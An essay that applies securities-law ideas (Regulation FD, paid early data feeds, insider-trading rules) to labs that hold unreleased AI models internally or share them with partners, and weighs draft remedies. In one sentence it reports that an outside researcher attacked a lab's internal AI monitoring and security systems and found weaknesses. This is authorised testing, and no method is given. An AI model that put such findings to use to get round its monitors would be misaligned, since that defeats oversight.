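For Anthropic, the first question is usually whether news about an unreleased model is material, and the SEC's warning about new products suggests that it often will be. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company's core business plan depends on AI that speeds up its own development. If so, a reasonable investor would want to know if a new internal model had doubled the pace of research, or had failed a safety test and would not be released. A small improvement on one benchmark would rarely be material.

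Suppose an Anthropic executive had told one fund manager on December 3 what the company's best unreleased model scored on its capabilities index. If the score was material and the manager had not promised confidentiality, Anthropic would have had to publish it immediately. The next day, Anthropic did publish scores for three unreleased models. If that disclosure reached the market properly, its executives can now discuss those scores with any investor, but not new scores from later tests.

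Since 2008 the SEC has accepted that posting news on a company's own website can satisfy Regulation FD if investors know to look there, and since 2013 it has taken a similar view of social media. In 2024 the betting company DraftKings paid $200,000 after its public relations firm posted about strong growth on the chief executive's personal accounts, where the company had not told investors to expect such news. An AI executive who hints at a new model on a personal account could create the same problem.

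The table shows how the rule would probably apply to material news about an unreleased Anthropic model.

| What happens | Must Anthropic publish the news? |
| --- | --- |
| An executive knowingly tells a hedge fund manager | Yes, at the same time |
| An executive tells her after she agrees to keep it confidential | No |
| An executive tells a newspaper | No |
| A researcher who never deals with investors tells a friend who is an analyst | Usually not, though this may be illegal tipping |
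| Anthropic tells a government agency that is testing the model | No |

The fourth row matters for a lab whose staff know far more than the public. Much of what outsiders learn about unreleased models comes from industry gossip, which Regulation FD barely affects. An analyst with many friends at AI companies may therefore stay better informed than one who relies on official announcements.

### A bank that previews a model

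Suppose Anthropic lets a bank's security team, under a confidentiality agreement, use an unreleased model for two months to look for flaws in the bank's systems. The team learns that the model is much better than anything on sale and that Anthropic plans to release it on March 12.

Both facts could affect Anthropic's share price, but under the agreement Anthropic does not have to publish them. A team member who secretly bought Anthropic shares would risk an insider trading case, like the bank's trader in the bookkeeping example. The agreement should also ban trading explicitly, so that nobody can claim they promised only to keep the information secret.

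The bank also employs an analyst who covers Anthropic but is not part of the team and has signed no agreement. The SEC explained in 2000 that a company can share information with one group inside a bank without being treated as having told the rest, but that the group's agreement does not permit the company to tell the others. If Anthropic's investor relations officer knowingly gives the analyst the release date, Anthropic must publish it at once.

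Suppose Anthropic also lets the bank's traders use the model, and they sign the same agreement. Like the hedge fund in the earlier example, they use it to predict the pump maker's recall from public documents, and make $2 million by selling the shares short. Regulation FD does not apply to this trade, because it covers only material information "regarding that issuer or its securities", and the issuer here is Anthropic, while the prediction is about the pump maker. A rival bank that asked for the model and was refused has no complaint under the rule either.

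The result would hardly change if the traders had signed no agreement. Anthropic would have given market professionals important information about its product by letting them see how well it worked, so it would have to disclose publicly that the model exists and is unusually capable. It would not have to let anyone else use the model, and the traders could keep searching public documents with it even though their competitors knew about it and had no access.

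Regulation FD's exclusion for people who agree to keep information confidential does little harm to other investors, because someone who has promised to keep a company's results secret usually cannot legally profit from them. But a bank with access to an unreleased AI model can keep everything about it secret and still profit from using it every day. An access rule that copied the exclusion would therefore exempt the arrangements it was meant to control, unless it also limited what partners could do with the model.

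## Markets that sell a head start

Regulation FD binds listed companies, but much of the news that moves share prices comes from other sources. Data distributors, newswires and stock exchanges have all sold information to some traders shortly before others received it, often openly. These sales are useful evidence on tiered access because researchers can tell, sometimes to the millisecond, when paying traders and everyone else got the information.

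### Two seconds with the Michigan index

The University of Michigan surveys American households about the economy to produce its Index of Consumer Sentiment, which often moves the stock market. Thomson Reuters, a financial news company, paid more than $1 million for the exclusive right to distribute the index from 2007. At 9:54:58 on release days, it sent the figure to a small group of high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second. Its other customers got the figure at 9:55:00, and the university posted it on its website at 10:00. *Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) cites a press report that only about a dozen firms had signed up for the earliest release, each paying over $6,000 a month.

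Hu and colleagues examined 54 releases between January 2009 and June 2013, using futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders exchanged 2,855 of these contracts, worth about $175 million, in the first second of early access, compared with 87 in a normal second. When the figure was well below economists' forecasts, the price fell by 0.104% on average in that first second, with nearly nine tenths of the fall coming within 200 milliseconds. Prices did not move significantly further after 9:55:00, so customers who got the news then traded at a price that already reflected it.

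Hu and colleagues conclude that early access made the market work better. When fast traders get a figure first, they trade mostly with each other, and the price has adjusted by the time others arrive. If everyone gets it at once, fast traders spend the next few seconds trading with slower people who have not yet reacted. To test this, Hu and colleagues compared the Michigan index with an index of business activity outside manufacturing, which everyone received at the same time. The table shows how far a surprise of typical size (one standard deviation) moved prices, in hundredths of a percent.

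| Index and period | First second | Next four seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan, with early access (2009–2013) | 8.26 | −0.44 |
| Comparison index, same years | 8.45 | 3.07 |
| Michigan, after early access ended (2013–2016) | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| Comparison index, same years | 1.34 | 1.19 |

The first two rows are good evidence that early access sped up the adjustment, and a second comparison index gave a similar result. The before-and-after evidence is weaker. Thomson Reuters stopped the early release in July 2013 under pressure from the New York Attorney General, and markets were much calmer in the following years. The estimated effect of early access on the later movement is 3.19 hundredths of a percent, but 1.88 of that comes from a change in the comparison index. As a percentage of the first second's movement, the later movement grew almost as much for the comparison index (from 36%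 to 89%) as for the Michigan index (from −5% to 58%).

### Where the early traders' profits came from

*Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much high-frequency traders made from the same two seconds. Its data cover 118 shares from January 2008 to August 2009 and identify the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. If these firms traded during the early window and reversed their trades soon after the public release, as the paper assumes, they made up to $41,637 on these shares. Scaled up to the more than 7,000 shares listed on the two main American exchanges, this comes to about $2.5 million.

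The larger figure is probably too high for shares alone, because about 97% of the profit came from shares in 40 large companies, which make up a third of the sample but presumably a much smaller part of the market. But the figure leaves out futures. Wu and colleagues also could not tell which of the 26 firms had paid for early access, so losses by firms that guessed wrong may have reduced the total.

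These profits fit with the finding that everyone traded at adjusted prices from 9:55:00, because the early group made its money from people who traded before then. A dozen firms dealing only with each other could not all have gained, so somebody without the figure must have been on the other side, most likely market makers and other traders with standing offers to buy or sell. Few can have been investors who happened to place an order at that moment, since only about 17 contracts would normally change hands in 200 milliseconds. But market makers have to recover such losses, and ordinary investors may have paid for them through slightly worse prices at other times.

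Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on general investors knowing about the early release and staying out of the market for those two seconds. High-frequency traders knew about it because Thomson Reuters featured the index in its marketing. Many other investors probably learned of it only from press reports in June 2013.

Individual shares may also have adjusted more slowly than futures. In Wu and colleagues' data, shares rose 0.0147% a second during the early window after good news, then 0.0100% a second in the two seconds after the public release. An early buyer could still sell at a profit to someone who had just seen the figure. Futures on the whole index are easier to trade, which may explain why Hu and colleagues found no such movement.

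### Company filings that reached subscribers first

American companies file their reports with the SEC, which publishes them on its EDGAR website. In 2014 a contractor also sent the filings to about forty subscribers, who paid roughly $15,000 a year each. Filings were supposed to arrive by both routes at once, but the website was often slow. Two researchers bought a subscription and recorded the delay. *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?* (Jackson, Jiang and Mitts, 2014) reports a median delay of 26 seconds between June and October 2014, though for a quarter of filings it was almost three minutes or longer. Neither the companies nor the traders controlled the delay, so it created a natural experiment.

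Subscribers traded on their lead. *Run EDGAR Run* (Rogers, Skinner and Zechman, 2017) studied reports of company insiders' trades and found that prices began to react about 30 seconds before the reports appeared on the website. Jackson and colleagues covered many kinds of filing and found a slower adjustment. Trading volume rose to about ten times its normal level in the first second, but prices barely moved for the next 100 seconds or so and took five to six minutes to absorb half of the news. Prices reacted faster to the Michigan index, most likely because a computer can instantly compare one number with a forecast, whereas a trader has to work out what a filing means. Market makers may also have been slow to notice that some of their customers knew more than they did.

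For each extra 100 seconds of delay, prices moved another 0.06% to 0.09% in the direction of the news, or about 0.25% for the most important filings. A subscriber with $1 million in the right shares would have gained $600 to $900 per 100 seconds, or about $2,500 on the most important filings. Not every subscriber will have guessed right, so these are possible gains rather than measured profits.

Subscribers could not know how long a particular delay would last, but they could guess from the time of day. The average was about 40 seconds at 9 a.m. and over four minutes just after 4 p.m., when many companies file. A trader who expects 40 seconds should buy at once, while one who expects four minutes can place smaller orders to avoid pushing up the price. Consistent with this, prices absorbed four to six times as much of the news per second of expected delay as per second of unexpected delay,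 measured against the share price at the end of the next day. The published version of the study, *Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information* (Bolandnazar, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), confirms that subscribers waited longer to make their first trade, and traded less intensively, when they expected a longer lead.

The public was also worse off for not knowing about the delay. When good news appeared on the website, people bought shares whose price had already risen on the same news. When subscribers had a lead of more than 100 seconds, about 30% of the price movement in the ten minutes after publication reversed within a few days. The reversal is only marginally significant in some versions of the test, but it did not occur after shorter delays or bad news. After the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the problem in October 2014, the SEC promised to post filings on its website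 before sending them to subscribers.

### Newswires and tolerated early access

Listed companies often publish their results through newswires. Some newswires sold direct feeds to high-speed traders, whose computers could act on an earnings surprise or an accounting restatement before most investors saw it. Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, called this "Insider Trading 2.0". In February 2014 he welcomed Business Wire's decision to stop such sales (New York Attorney General, 2014), and Marketwired followed in March, according to AP's *NY official says Marketwired to limit trader sales*. Marketwired told IR Magazine that the sales had complied with the rules and that it had decided to end them before hearing from the attorney general.

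PR Newswire already refused to sell its main feed to high-frequency traders before it formalized the policy in an agreement with the attorney general. The agreement requires customers to certify every year that they do not use the feed for high-frequency trading, according to Legal Newsline's *PR Newswire makes policy formal, won’t deliver to high-frequency traders*. PR Newswire also agreed to advise companies to publish their news after the market closes at 4 p.m.

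Bullard thinks the newswire sales were illegal insider trading and that rating agencies may have similarly sold early access to their announcements. Yet the attorney general settled for voluntary agreements that nobody could enforce, and the SEC did nothing. Bullard infers that regulators have quietly accepted Manne's case for insider trading, as long as the information changes hands in an organised market. Even if everyone receives news simultaneously, a few firms with very fast computers will always trade on it before the investing public can. If the sale of early access were banned, the same firms would therefore still get ahead, by using their speed instead of buying a head start.

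The argument has some force for leads of a few milliseconds, but regulators' inaction is weak evidence of a policy. They may have doubted they could win in court, or had more urgent cases. The SEC also promised to fix its own filing system within two months of the press reports, which it had little reason to do if it approved of such markets. And even if nobody can remove a lead of a millisecond, it may still be possible to remove one of several minutes, and especially one of several months.

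### Equal terms for exchange data and server space

Stock exchanges may sell faster access as long as they offer it on fair terms. In the United States, investors can follow share prices on a consolidated feed that combines data from all exchanges, or buy a faster direct feed from each exchange. Rule 603 of the SEC's Regulation NMS requires exchanges to sell their data on terms that are fair, reasonable and not unreasonably discriminatory. An exchange may not send data to direct customers before it sends it to the consolidated feed, although the direct customers may still receive it sooner. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange paid $5 million to settle SEC charges that it had sent some data to direct customers first.

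Traders can also use co-location, which means renting space for their servers inside an exchange's data centre. US exchanges must file their co-location prices and conditions with the SEC and may not discriminate unfairly between customers. Exchanges commonly give every co-located customer a cable of the same length, so that servers closer to the exchange's own computers get no advantage over those farther away. European law also requires co-location terms to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

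A pensioner still cannot compete with a high-frequency trader, but another trading firm can buy the same feed for the same fee. Brudney's objection to advantages that others cannot lawfully match would therefore not apply. The drawback is that each firm has to keep buying faster equipment to avoid falling behind.

### Auctions that ignore small leads

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, describe a company that spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a message's round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds. They blame such spending on exchanges handling orders one at a time, in order of arrival.

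Suppose a market maker is offering a share at $50.02 when news makes it worth $50.10. The market maker tries to withdraw the offer while nine fast traders try to accept it. If all ten are equally fast, the market maker succeeds only one time in ten and otherwise loses eight cents. It has to charge all its customers a little more to cover these losses.

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges instead hold an auction every tenth of a second, treating all orders within that interval as simultaneous and filling them at a single price. The market maker would then usually have time to withdraw its offer. If it didn't, the nine traders would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards $50.10. Being a tenth of a millisecond faster would help only if the news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which would happen one time in a thousand.

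If only one exchange made this change, it might lose customers who want to trade immediately. The auctions also do little about a lead longer than the interval between them. Someone who received the Michigan index two seconds early could have traded in about twenty auctions before the public learned the figure.

### Letting companies sell early access

Regulation FD prevents a company from selling one investor early access to its results. In *Making a Market for Corporate Disclosure*, Haeberle and Henderson propose repealing that restriction. A company planning to publish news at 2 p.m. could sell it seconds, minutes or hours earlier if it did so openly, offered it to all buyers without discrimination, and published everything within a few hours of the first sale. Other existing disclosure requirements would remain.

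The aim of selling early access is to get companies to publish more. A company now pays to prepare additional information and then has to give it away. If funds, journalists and corporate watchdogs would pay for, say, machine-readable monthly sales figures, the company would have a reason to produce them, and the public would get them later the same day. Long-term investors would know when the early-access period was and could avoid trading during it.

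Haeberle and Henderson acknowledge several possible drawbacks but leave them to other work. Outside analysts might do less research, which could make prices less accurate overall. Selling early access might seem unfair even if it harmed nobody. And traders may pay a lot for information that has little value to society. A fund might pay $1 million to learn a sales figure an hour early, although hardly anyone makes a better decision because the share price adjusted at 1 p.m. instead of 2 p.m.

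Kyle's model also suggests that an open offer can still produce an exclusive deal. In the earlier example, a single informed trader expects to earn $2 million, while two would expect to earn only $943,000 each. If the company offered its news to everyone at the same price of $1.9 million, one buyer would accept and no second buyer would want to. To prevent this, a rule would have to limit the price or require a minimum number of buyers.

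The plan's protection for ordinary investors also conflicts with its source of revenue. If most people without the information stayed out of the early-access period, funds would gain less from trading on the news and pay less for it. Journalists and watchdogs might still pay, but probably not enough to persuade a company to produce much more information.

### A lead of months instead of seconds

An investor who knew about the Michigan arrangement could protect herself by waiting two seconds. A three-month lead in AI is about four million times as long, and nobody with savings to invest or bills to pay can stay out of the market for that long. Therefore, the most reassuring finding about early access, that other people could trade afterwards, has little bearing on AI.

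The Michigan figure also lost its trading value once prices had adjusted to it, whereas a fund with access to a restricted model can keep making new discoveries. Even if prices adjust to each discovery within minutes, the adjustment protects only people who trade after it.

Early access to an AI model may bring more benefit to set against this harm. Early access to the Michigan index made prices accurate a few seconds sooner, at most. A fund that used a model to detect a dangerous pump three weeks before anyone else could make prices more accurate for those three weeks, and might even prevent accidents if it published its finding. But these benefits don't require the fund to have exclusive access, and competitors with the same model might find the problem just as soon.

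The SEC filings suggest that a partner would trade differently depending on how long it expected its lead to last. If a bank's trading desk knew that a model would go on public sale in two weeks, it would probably use the model quickly, and its large orders would move prices and reveal some of what it had learned. If the desk expected to have the model to itself for a year, it could spread out its trades and hide them among other people's orders. A short lead with a published end date should therefore cost other traders less than a long or open-ended one, although it might tempt the desk to act on the model's mistakes before anyone had checked them.

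Labs should probably also disclose which trading firms have a restricted model and when they got it. A market maker who knew that a customer had the model could quote more cautiously, though nobody could avoid those firms for months. The public's overreaction to stale filings shows that people can lose money by not knowing that somebody else has already traded on the same information.

AI labs would find it harder than exchanges to offer every customer equal terms. An exchange can rent out another rack or lengthen a cable without endangering anyone, but a lab may have good reason to refuse a paying customer who could misuse its model. PR Newswire's certificates may be easier to adapt, since they restrict what customers do with the feed. A lab could let a bank's security team use its model to find software flaws if the bank certified that its traders would not use the model. The lab would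 then have to check how the bank was using the model, because the bank's trades might not show that a trader had used it to read public documents.

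## Choosing a rule for tiered AI access

Securities law suggests eight remedies for a lasting access gap. Some closely resemble existing proposals for AI, while others are inferences. Each remedy below starts with a one-sentence draft, which is an adaptation and not the text of an actual bill.

An invented case makes the remedies easier to compare. Suppose a lab puts a new model to work on January 1 and plans to sell it on July 1, when its rivals should also have caught up. Until then, only its staff and 50 partners have the model. One partner is a bank, which joined to look for flaws in its own systems but has also let its trading desk use the model. Nine competing banks asked for access, and the lab refused. Without any rule, the following happens in those six months:

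- Ten employees short a bookkeeping software company before the release and make $180,000 each, or $1.8 million together.
- The bank's trading desk finds one mispriced share a month. As the only informed trader in Kyle's model it makes $2 million each time, or $12 million in total, at the expense of ordinary traders.
- The lab sells a bookkeeping application that runs on the new model, and takes $3 million of sales a month, or $18 million, from developers who cannot buy the model.
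- A team of 20 outside auditors works 1.5 times as fast with the best public model, while the new model makes the lab's staff 2.8 times as fast.
- The partners' software has 1,000 flaws that the model can find. Each month the partners repair half of those that remain, so they have repaired 984 by July.

The figures of 1.5 and 2.8 come from the forecast for June 2028 in *Model access for third-parties*. The last item is a benefit that a badly designed rule could destroy.

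### Trading bans and pre-clearance

> Nobody who knows nonpublic facts about an unreleased model may trade or bet on anything those facts could affect, and this includes the lab itself. Everyone with access must get approval before trading individual shares.

Most listed companies let insiders trade company shares only during a set window each quarter. Some also require the company's chief lawyer to approve each trade. Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, found that insiders generally made higher profits on trades during restricted periods, but substantially lower profits if the chief lawyer had to approve the trade. Companies that require approval may be stricter in other ways too, but the result suggests that trading windows alone do not prevent much informed trading.

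If the ten employees obeyed this rule, they would not make their $1.8 million. The law already forbids most such trades, so the draft mainly extends the ban to bets on release dates and trades by the lab itself. It would not affect the bank's $12 million, because the trading desk uses public facts about other companies and needs no secret information about the model.

The main drawback is that honest staff who always know about an unreleased model may never be free to sell the shares they receive as pay. The lab could have new staff choose a schedule of sales when they join, before they learn about any unreleased models.

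A temporary blackout can also give away the secret it is meant to protect. Guay, Kim and Tsui (2021), in *Determinants of Insider Trading Windows*, found that news of mergers or changes in top management tended to follow companies' one-off blackouts. If the lab told its partners on June 20 to stop trading software shares, they could guess why. A list of forbidden companies would be worse, since it would show employees exactly which companies the lab expected to hurt. A permanent ban on trading individual shares, with an exception for broad index funds, would not reveal any of this information.

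### Public notice of internal models

> A lab must publish a model's main test scores, its uses and a list of the organisations that have it. The lab must do this within 14 days of first using the model for its own research or giving it to an outsider, and at least every 90 days after that.

This resembles Regulation FD and Form 8-K, except that the duty applies whether or not the lab has told an investor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that labs report how internal models differ from public ones, how long the models work without human direction, how many employees have access, and what share of the computing power used to run models goes to internal ones. Labs would update test scores after every major change or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

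In the invented case, outsiders would learn of the model by January 15 instead of July 1. The employees would have two weeks to trade on its existence instead of six months, although the release date would still be secret. The trading desk would lose little, because outsiders who knew that the bank had a better model still wouldn't know which share it would sell next.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that competitors could learn about a new training run from notices long before release. If a lab revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details confidentially to auditors and regulators. This seems reasonable for computing power, but less so for test scores, which excluded firms most need to know.

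Existing rules cover part of this. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks developers to describe how they have used a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies what labs should disclose about internal models. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) propose adding an item on AI incidents to Form 8-K. Their examples are mostly failures, such as major outages, so a drafter would have to add the arrival of a much better model. They also want large private companies to file reports, since a rule for listed companies alone would miss any lab that stays private.

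A lab could try to avoid the duty by calling its model an experiment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so blurred that working internal systems could escape regulation entirely. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at what the model does, so one that writes training code or generates training data counts even if some outsiders also have it.

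### A cap on the lag

> After three months of using a model for its own research or sharing it with partners, a lab must sell the public an equally capable model on ordinary terms, unless a regulator allows a delay for safety.

The closest parallel in securities law is the European duty to publish inside information as soon as possible, with delay allowed under strict conditions. But publishing a fact is much easier than selling a product, and no securities rule requires investors to share superior technology.

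A three-month cap would halve the trading desk's profit to $6 million and the developers' lost sales to $9 million. Outside auditors would have a model three months old instead of six, making them twice as fast as without AI rather than 1.5 times as fast. However, the partners would have repaired only 875 flaws by the time attackers could buy the model, leaving 125 open instead of 16. The cap could also keep the lab from building its useful application. If the lab needed $12 million of early sales to justify the work, three months would bring in only $9 million.

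The blog post *Proposal* suggests making Project Glasswing a standard process for all labs, with a similar period of two to three months. Its author thinks this is long enough for partners to patch critical software but too short to give them a serious advantage. A commenter replied that a few months is still a significant part of the time between models.

Unlike a cap in months, a cap in index points would automatically give labs less time when progress speeds up. A lab would reach a 3.5-point limit in three months if progress were 14 points a year, but in less than two months at 23 points a year. Anthropic's internal lead in November was 6.9 points on its own index, so under that limit it would have had to release something better or ask for an extension.

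Labs would have strong reasons to evade a cap. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected public release. One thought labs would sell only cheaper models trained to imitate the best one. A lab could also retrain its model slightly every ten weeks and claim that the time limit had restarted, or sell the model but block its use for AI research, as Anthropic does with Fable. The time limit should therefore start when a lab first reaches a given level of capability, regardless of the model's name, and labs should need the regulator's approval to block any use.

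### Admission on published terms

> A lab that gives a restricted model to any outsider must publish its conditions for access, admit everyone who meets them on the same terms, and explain each refusal in writing.

The SEC has a similar rule for alternative trading systems, private marketplaces that work much like stock exchanges. The rule applies to a stock once a system has handled at least 5% of that stock's average daily trading in four of the past six months. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 301(b)(5) under Regulation ATS* (2020), the system must then have written standards for access, apply them fairly, and keep records of whom it admits and refuses. It may limit a service to one class of customer if it has a reasonable justification in writing.

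*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, contains the most detailed proposal of this kind for AI. It adapts the law that stopped American telephone companies from favouring some customers. The proposal would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability and "version availability". The last term matters most here because it would cover a lab that gives a new model to one bank and refuses it to another. The draft also covers customers that the lab owns or has invested in, and would bar the lab from favouring them when computing power is scarce. A lab could still offer different tiers at different prices on the open market.

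In the invented case, all ten banks would get the model. If their trading desks all used it, ordinary traders would lose $6.9 million over six months instead of $12 million, and each bank would make about $690,000. The nine new banks could also repair their own systems. If those systems have another 200 flaws, the ten banks and the other partners would repair 1,181 of the 1,200 total by July.

Windsurf is the draft's main test case. The company had annualised revenue of $100 million when Anthropic gave it five days' notice that it would lose access. The draft would have prevented that cutoff. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That is a fair objection to supplying a rival lab, which might learn from the model's answers, but it is weaker for Windsurf because OpenAI had not yet bought the company and never did.

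Anyone who adapts this draft should change some of its wording. The draft does not define "similarly situated", so a lab could claim that the banks it refused had weaker security. It protects customers, and a lab's researchers are not customers, so it would not stop the lab from keeping its best model entirely to itself. The exceptions also seem to contain a mistake. Under them, nothing in the text requires a lab to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", but Ramzanali and Rajan presumably meant that nothing prevents a lab from doing so.

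Ramzanali and Wheeler think Congress is the best route, because a rule from the Federal Trade Commission would surely end up in court and antitrust suits could only target one lab at a time. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already forbids large platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI.

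Equal terms can still be demanding. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that access should narrow as a model becomes more capable and potentially harmful, with frontier models open only to vetted organisations and purposes. A lab could follow this and still apply the same conditions to everyone. But a critic of *Proposal* expects vetting to favour organisations that are already powerful or that powerful ones vouch for. The post's author suggested rotating the groups that get early access, but the critic replied that the lab would only rotate among similar organisations. If the lab publishes its conditions, a refused applicant can at least show that a less qualified one was accepted.

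A lab could escape the duty by admitting nobody. In the hypothetical case, that would mean dropping all 50 partners, who would then fix none of their flaws before July. The conditions must therefore be easy for a lab to apply.

### Limits on what partners may do

> A partner may use a restricted model and its findings only for the purposes named in the contract, and never for trading. The lab may not use what it learns from the partner to compete with the partner.

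A promise of confidentiality alone would not stop the bank from trading with the model. PR Newswire's ban on using its feed for high-frequency trading is a rough precedent for prohibiting that.

If the contract's limits prevent three quarters of the trading desk's use of the model, ordinary traders lose $3 million instead of $12 million, and the security team keeps working as before. With a three-month cap, ordinary traders would lose $6 million, so the contract protects them better as long as it prevents more than half of the desk's use.

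*Proposal* argues that partners would find it hard to use the model for an unrelated project unnoticed, because the model runs centrally and the lab can review how they use it. But the post's critic warned that organisations often have less control over their own people than they think. The bank's security team might also use the model to find a serious flaw in a listed supplier's software and mention it to the trading desk, which could then short the supplier's shares without using the model itself. The draft therefore covers the model's findings as well as the model.

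To see whether the bank is trading with the model, the lab must also look at the bank's requests, which may reveal its weaknesses and business plans. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that banks and other companies fear that sharing such knowledge with developers could help train future competitors. The second half of the draft addresses this, as does a clause in Ramzanali and Rajan's text against using a customer's nonpublic business information to compete with it. An independent reviewer could read the logs in the lab's place, and would also have less reason to overlook misuse by an important customer.

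### Return of profits

> Anyone who breaks a trading ban or a contract limit on a restricted model must pay all the resulting profit into a public fund, whatever they intended.

Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act is stricter than this draft. The US Code's *Directors, officers, and principal stockholders* (2020) requires a company's directors, officers and owners of more than 10% of its shares to give the company any profit they make by buying and selling its shares less than six months apart. Nobody has to prove that they used inside information. If the company does not sue within 60 days of a shareholder's request, the shareholder can sue on its behalf.

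The courts calculate the profit harshly. LexPlug's *Smolowe v. Delendo Corporation* explains that they match the lowest purchase price with the highest sale price, and in *Adler v. W Klawans* a court refused to deduct losses. Suppose a lab's finance director buys 1,000 of its shares at $100 in February and sells them at $90 in March, then buys 1,000 at $110 in April and sells them at $120 in June. She has broken even, losing $10,000 and then gaining $10,000. But the court matches the $100 purchase with the $120 sale, ignores the other two trades, and makes her pay $20,000.

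This works for a few executives, who can wait six months, but it would be absurd for a bank. If a bank bought a million shares and sold a million, with the purchases and the sales each spread evenly between $49 and $51, it would make nothing yet owe about $500,000. Section 16 exempts dealers' ordinary market-making for similar reasons. A rule for partners must therefore cover only trades that break a ban or a contract, and somebody has to prove which ones did. Even then, the money would go to a fund and not to the people who lost it, who are hard to identify.

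The windfall clause is a much broader way to return profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits to humanity at large. The amount depends on the company's profits as a share of world output:

| Profits as a share of world output | Donation from the profits in this band |
| --- | --- |
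| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and donates about $488 billion. If it had a 1% chance of ever earning that much, the promise would cost it about $649 million in today's terms, even if it had to pay every year afterwards. They therefore think companies might sign before anyone knows which of them will win.

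*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a windfall clause to a model of a race between AI developers. The clause commits the winner to giving away a fraction of its profit, which makes winning worth less and should weaken the temptation to neglect safety in order to win. The losers may also mind losing less if the donations go to causes they support.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a tax might be better, but companies can sign a promise without waiting for a political majority, and the donations can cross borders. They also worry about evasion through accounting tricks. The clause does almost nothing about ordinary access gaps. If world output were $120 trillion, a lab would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit, and a bank that made $12 million with the lab's model would owe nothing.

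### Selling early access openly

> A lab may charge extra for early access only if it offers every qualified buyer the same price, admits at least ten competing buyers in each industry, and publishes the date early access ends.

Exchanges and data vendors sell faster feeds on roughly this basis, and Haeberle and Henderson would let listed companies do the same with their news. For AI, a price would at least replace lobbying and private favours. It would also show how much early access is worth, which nobody outside the labs currently knows.

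But selling the advantage does not make it less harmful. In the invented case, one bank would pay up to $12 million for six months of exclusive access, while ten banks would pay at most $6.9 million together, which is the reason for the minimum of ten. With ten banks, ordinary traders would still lose the $6.9 million, and most of it would go to the lab instead of the banks. The lab would also have a reason to delay the public release, because it could charge more for a longer period of early access.

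An auction would also give access to the wrong users. A hospital that wants to repair its systems might bid $100,000, while a trading desk would bid up to $690,000. Prices are a sensible way to ration scarce computing power among buyers who want the model for similar work, but only after a contract bars trading.

### Equal access for auditors and researchers

> A lab that uses a new model for its own research must give approved auditors, safety researchers and regulators the same model, at cost, within 14 days.

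Listed companies must let outside accountants examine their books, and the accountants keep what they see confidential. *Model access for third-parties* goes further by proposing that independent researchers be able to use a lab's best models for their own work. It suggests this might be better than giving the researchers' organisations ten times as many staff.

The benefit is smaller in the invented case, which uses an early stage of the forecast. The 20 auditors currently do the work of 30 people without AI. With the new model they would do the work of 56, which would take about 37 auditors using the public model. The claim about ten times as many staff depends on much faster progress later.

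An outside group may be allowed to test a model without being allowed to use it for its own work. A commenter on the post noted that OpenAI let METR evaluate a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before release. The author replied that this did not necessarily let METR use the model to speed up its own research. Testing is still valuable. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

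The post leaves governments off its list because they have other ways to put pressure on labs. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that the draft should include regulators. In April 2026 the Fed and the Treasury called in the heads of America's largest banks to warn them about Mythos Preview. The Fed then went at least three months without access to the model, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), while some of the banks it had warned were repairing their systems.

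Giving more people access creates more opportunities for theft. One commenter thought the extra risk would be small if outsiders with access numbered about a fifth of the lab's employees. A greater problem is that outsiders who depend on a lab's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. Another commenter thought it reasonable for METR to keep any special access quiet so that other organisations wouldn't pester labs for it too. If organisations had a legal right to access, they would no longer have that reason to keep it quiet.

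Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest a cheaper substitute that anyone could use. A lab that releases a frontier model would also have to publish a small "analog" model with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, trained on the same data and taught to imitate the large one. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. The smallest analog permitted for a frontier model with 5 trillion parameters would have 25 billion. If cost rose in proportion to size, that analog might cost about $290,000, which is still very little for a frontier lab.

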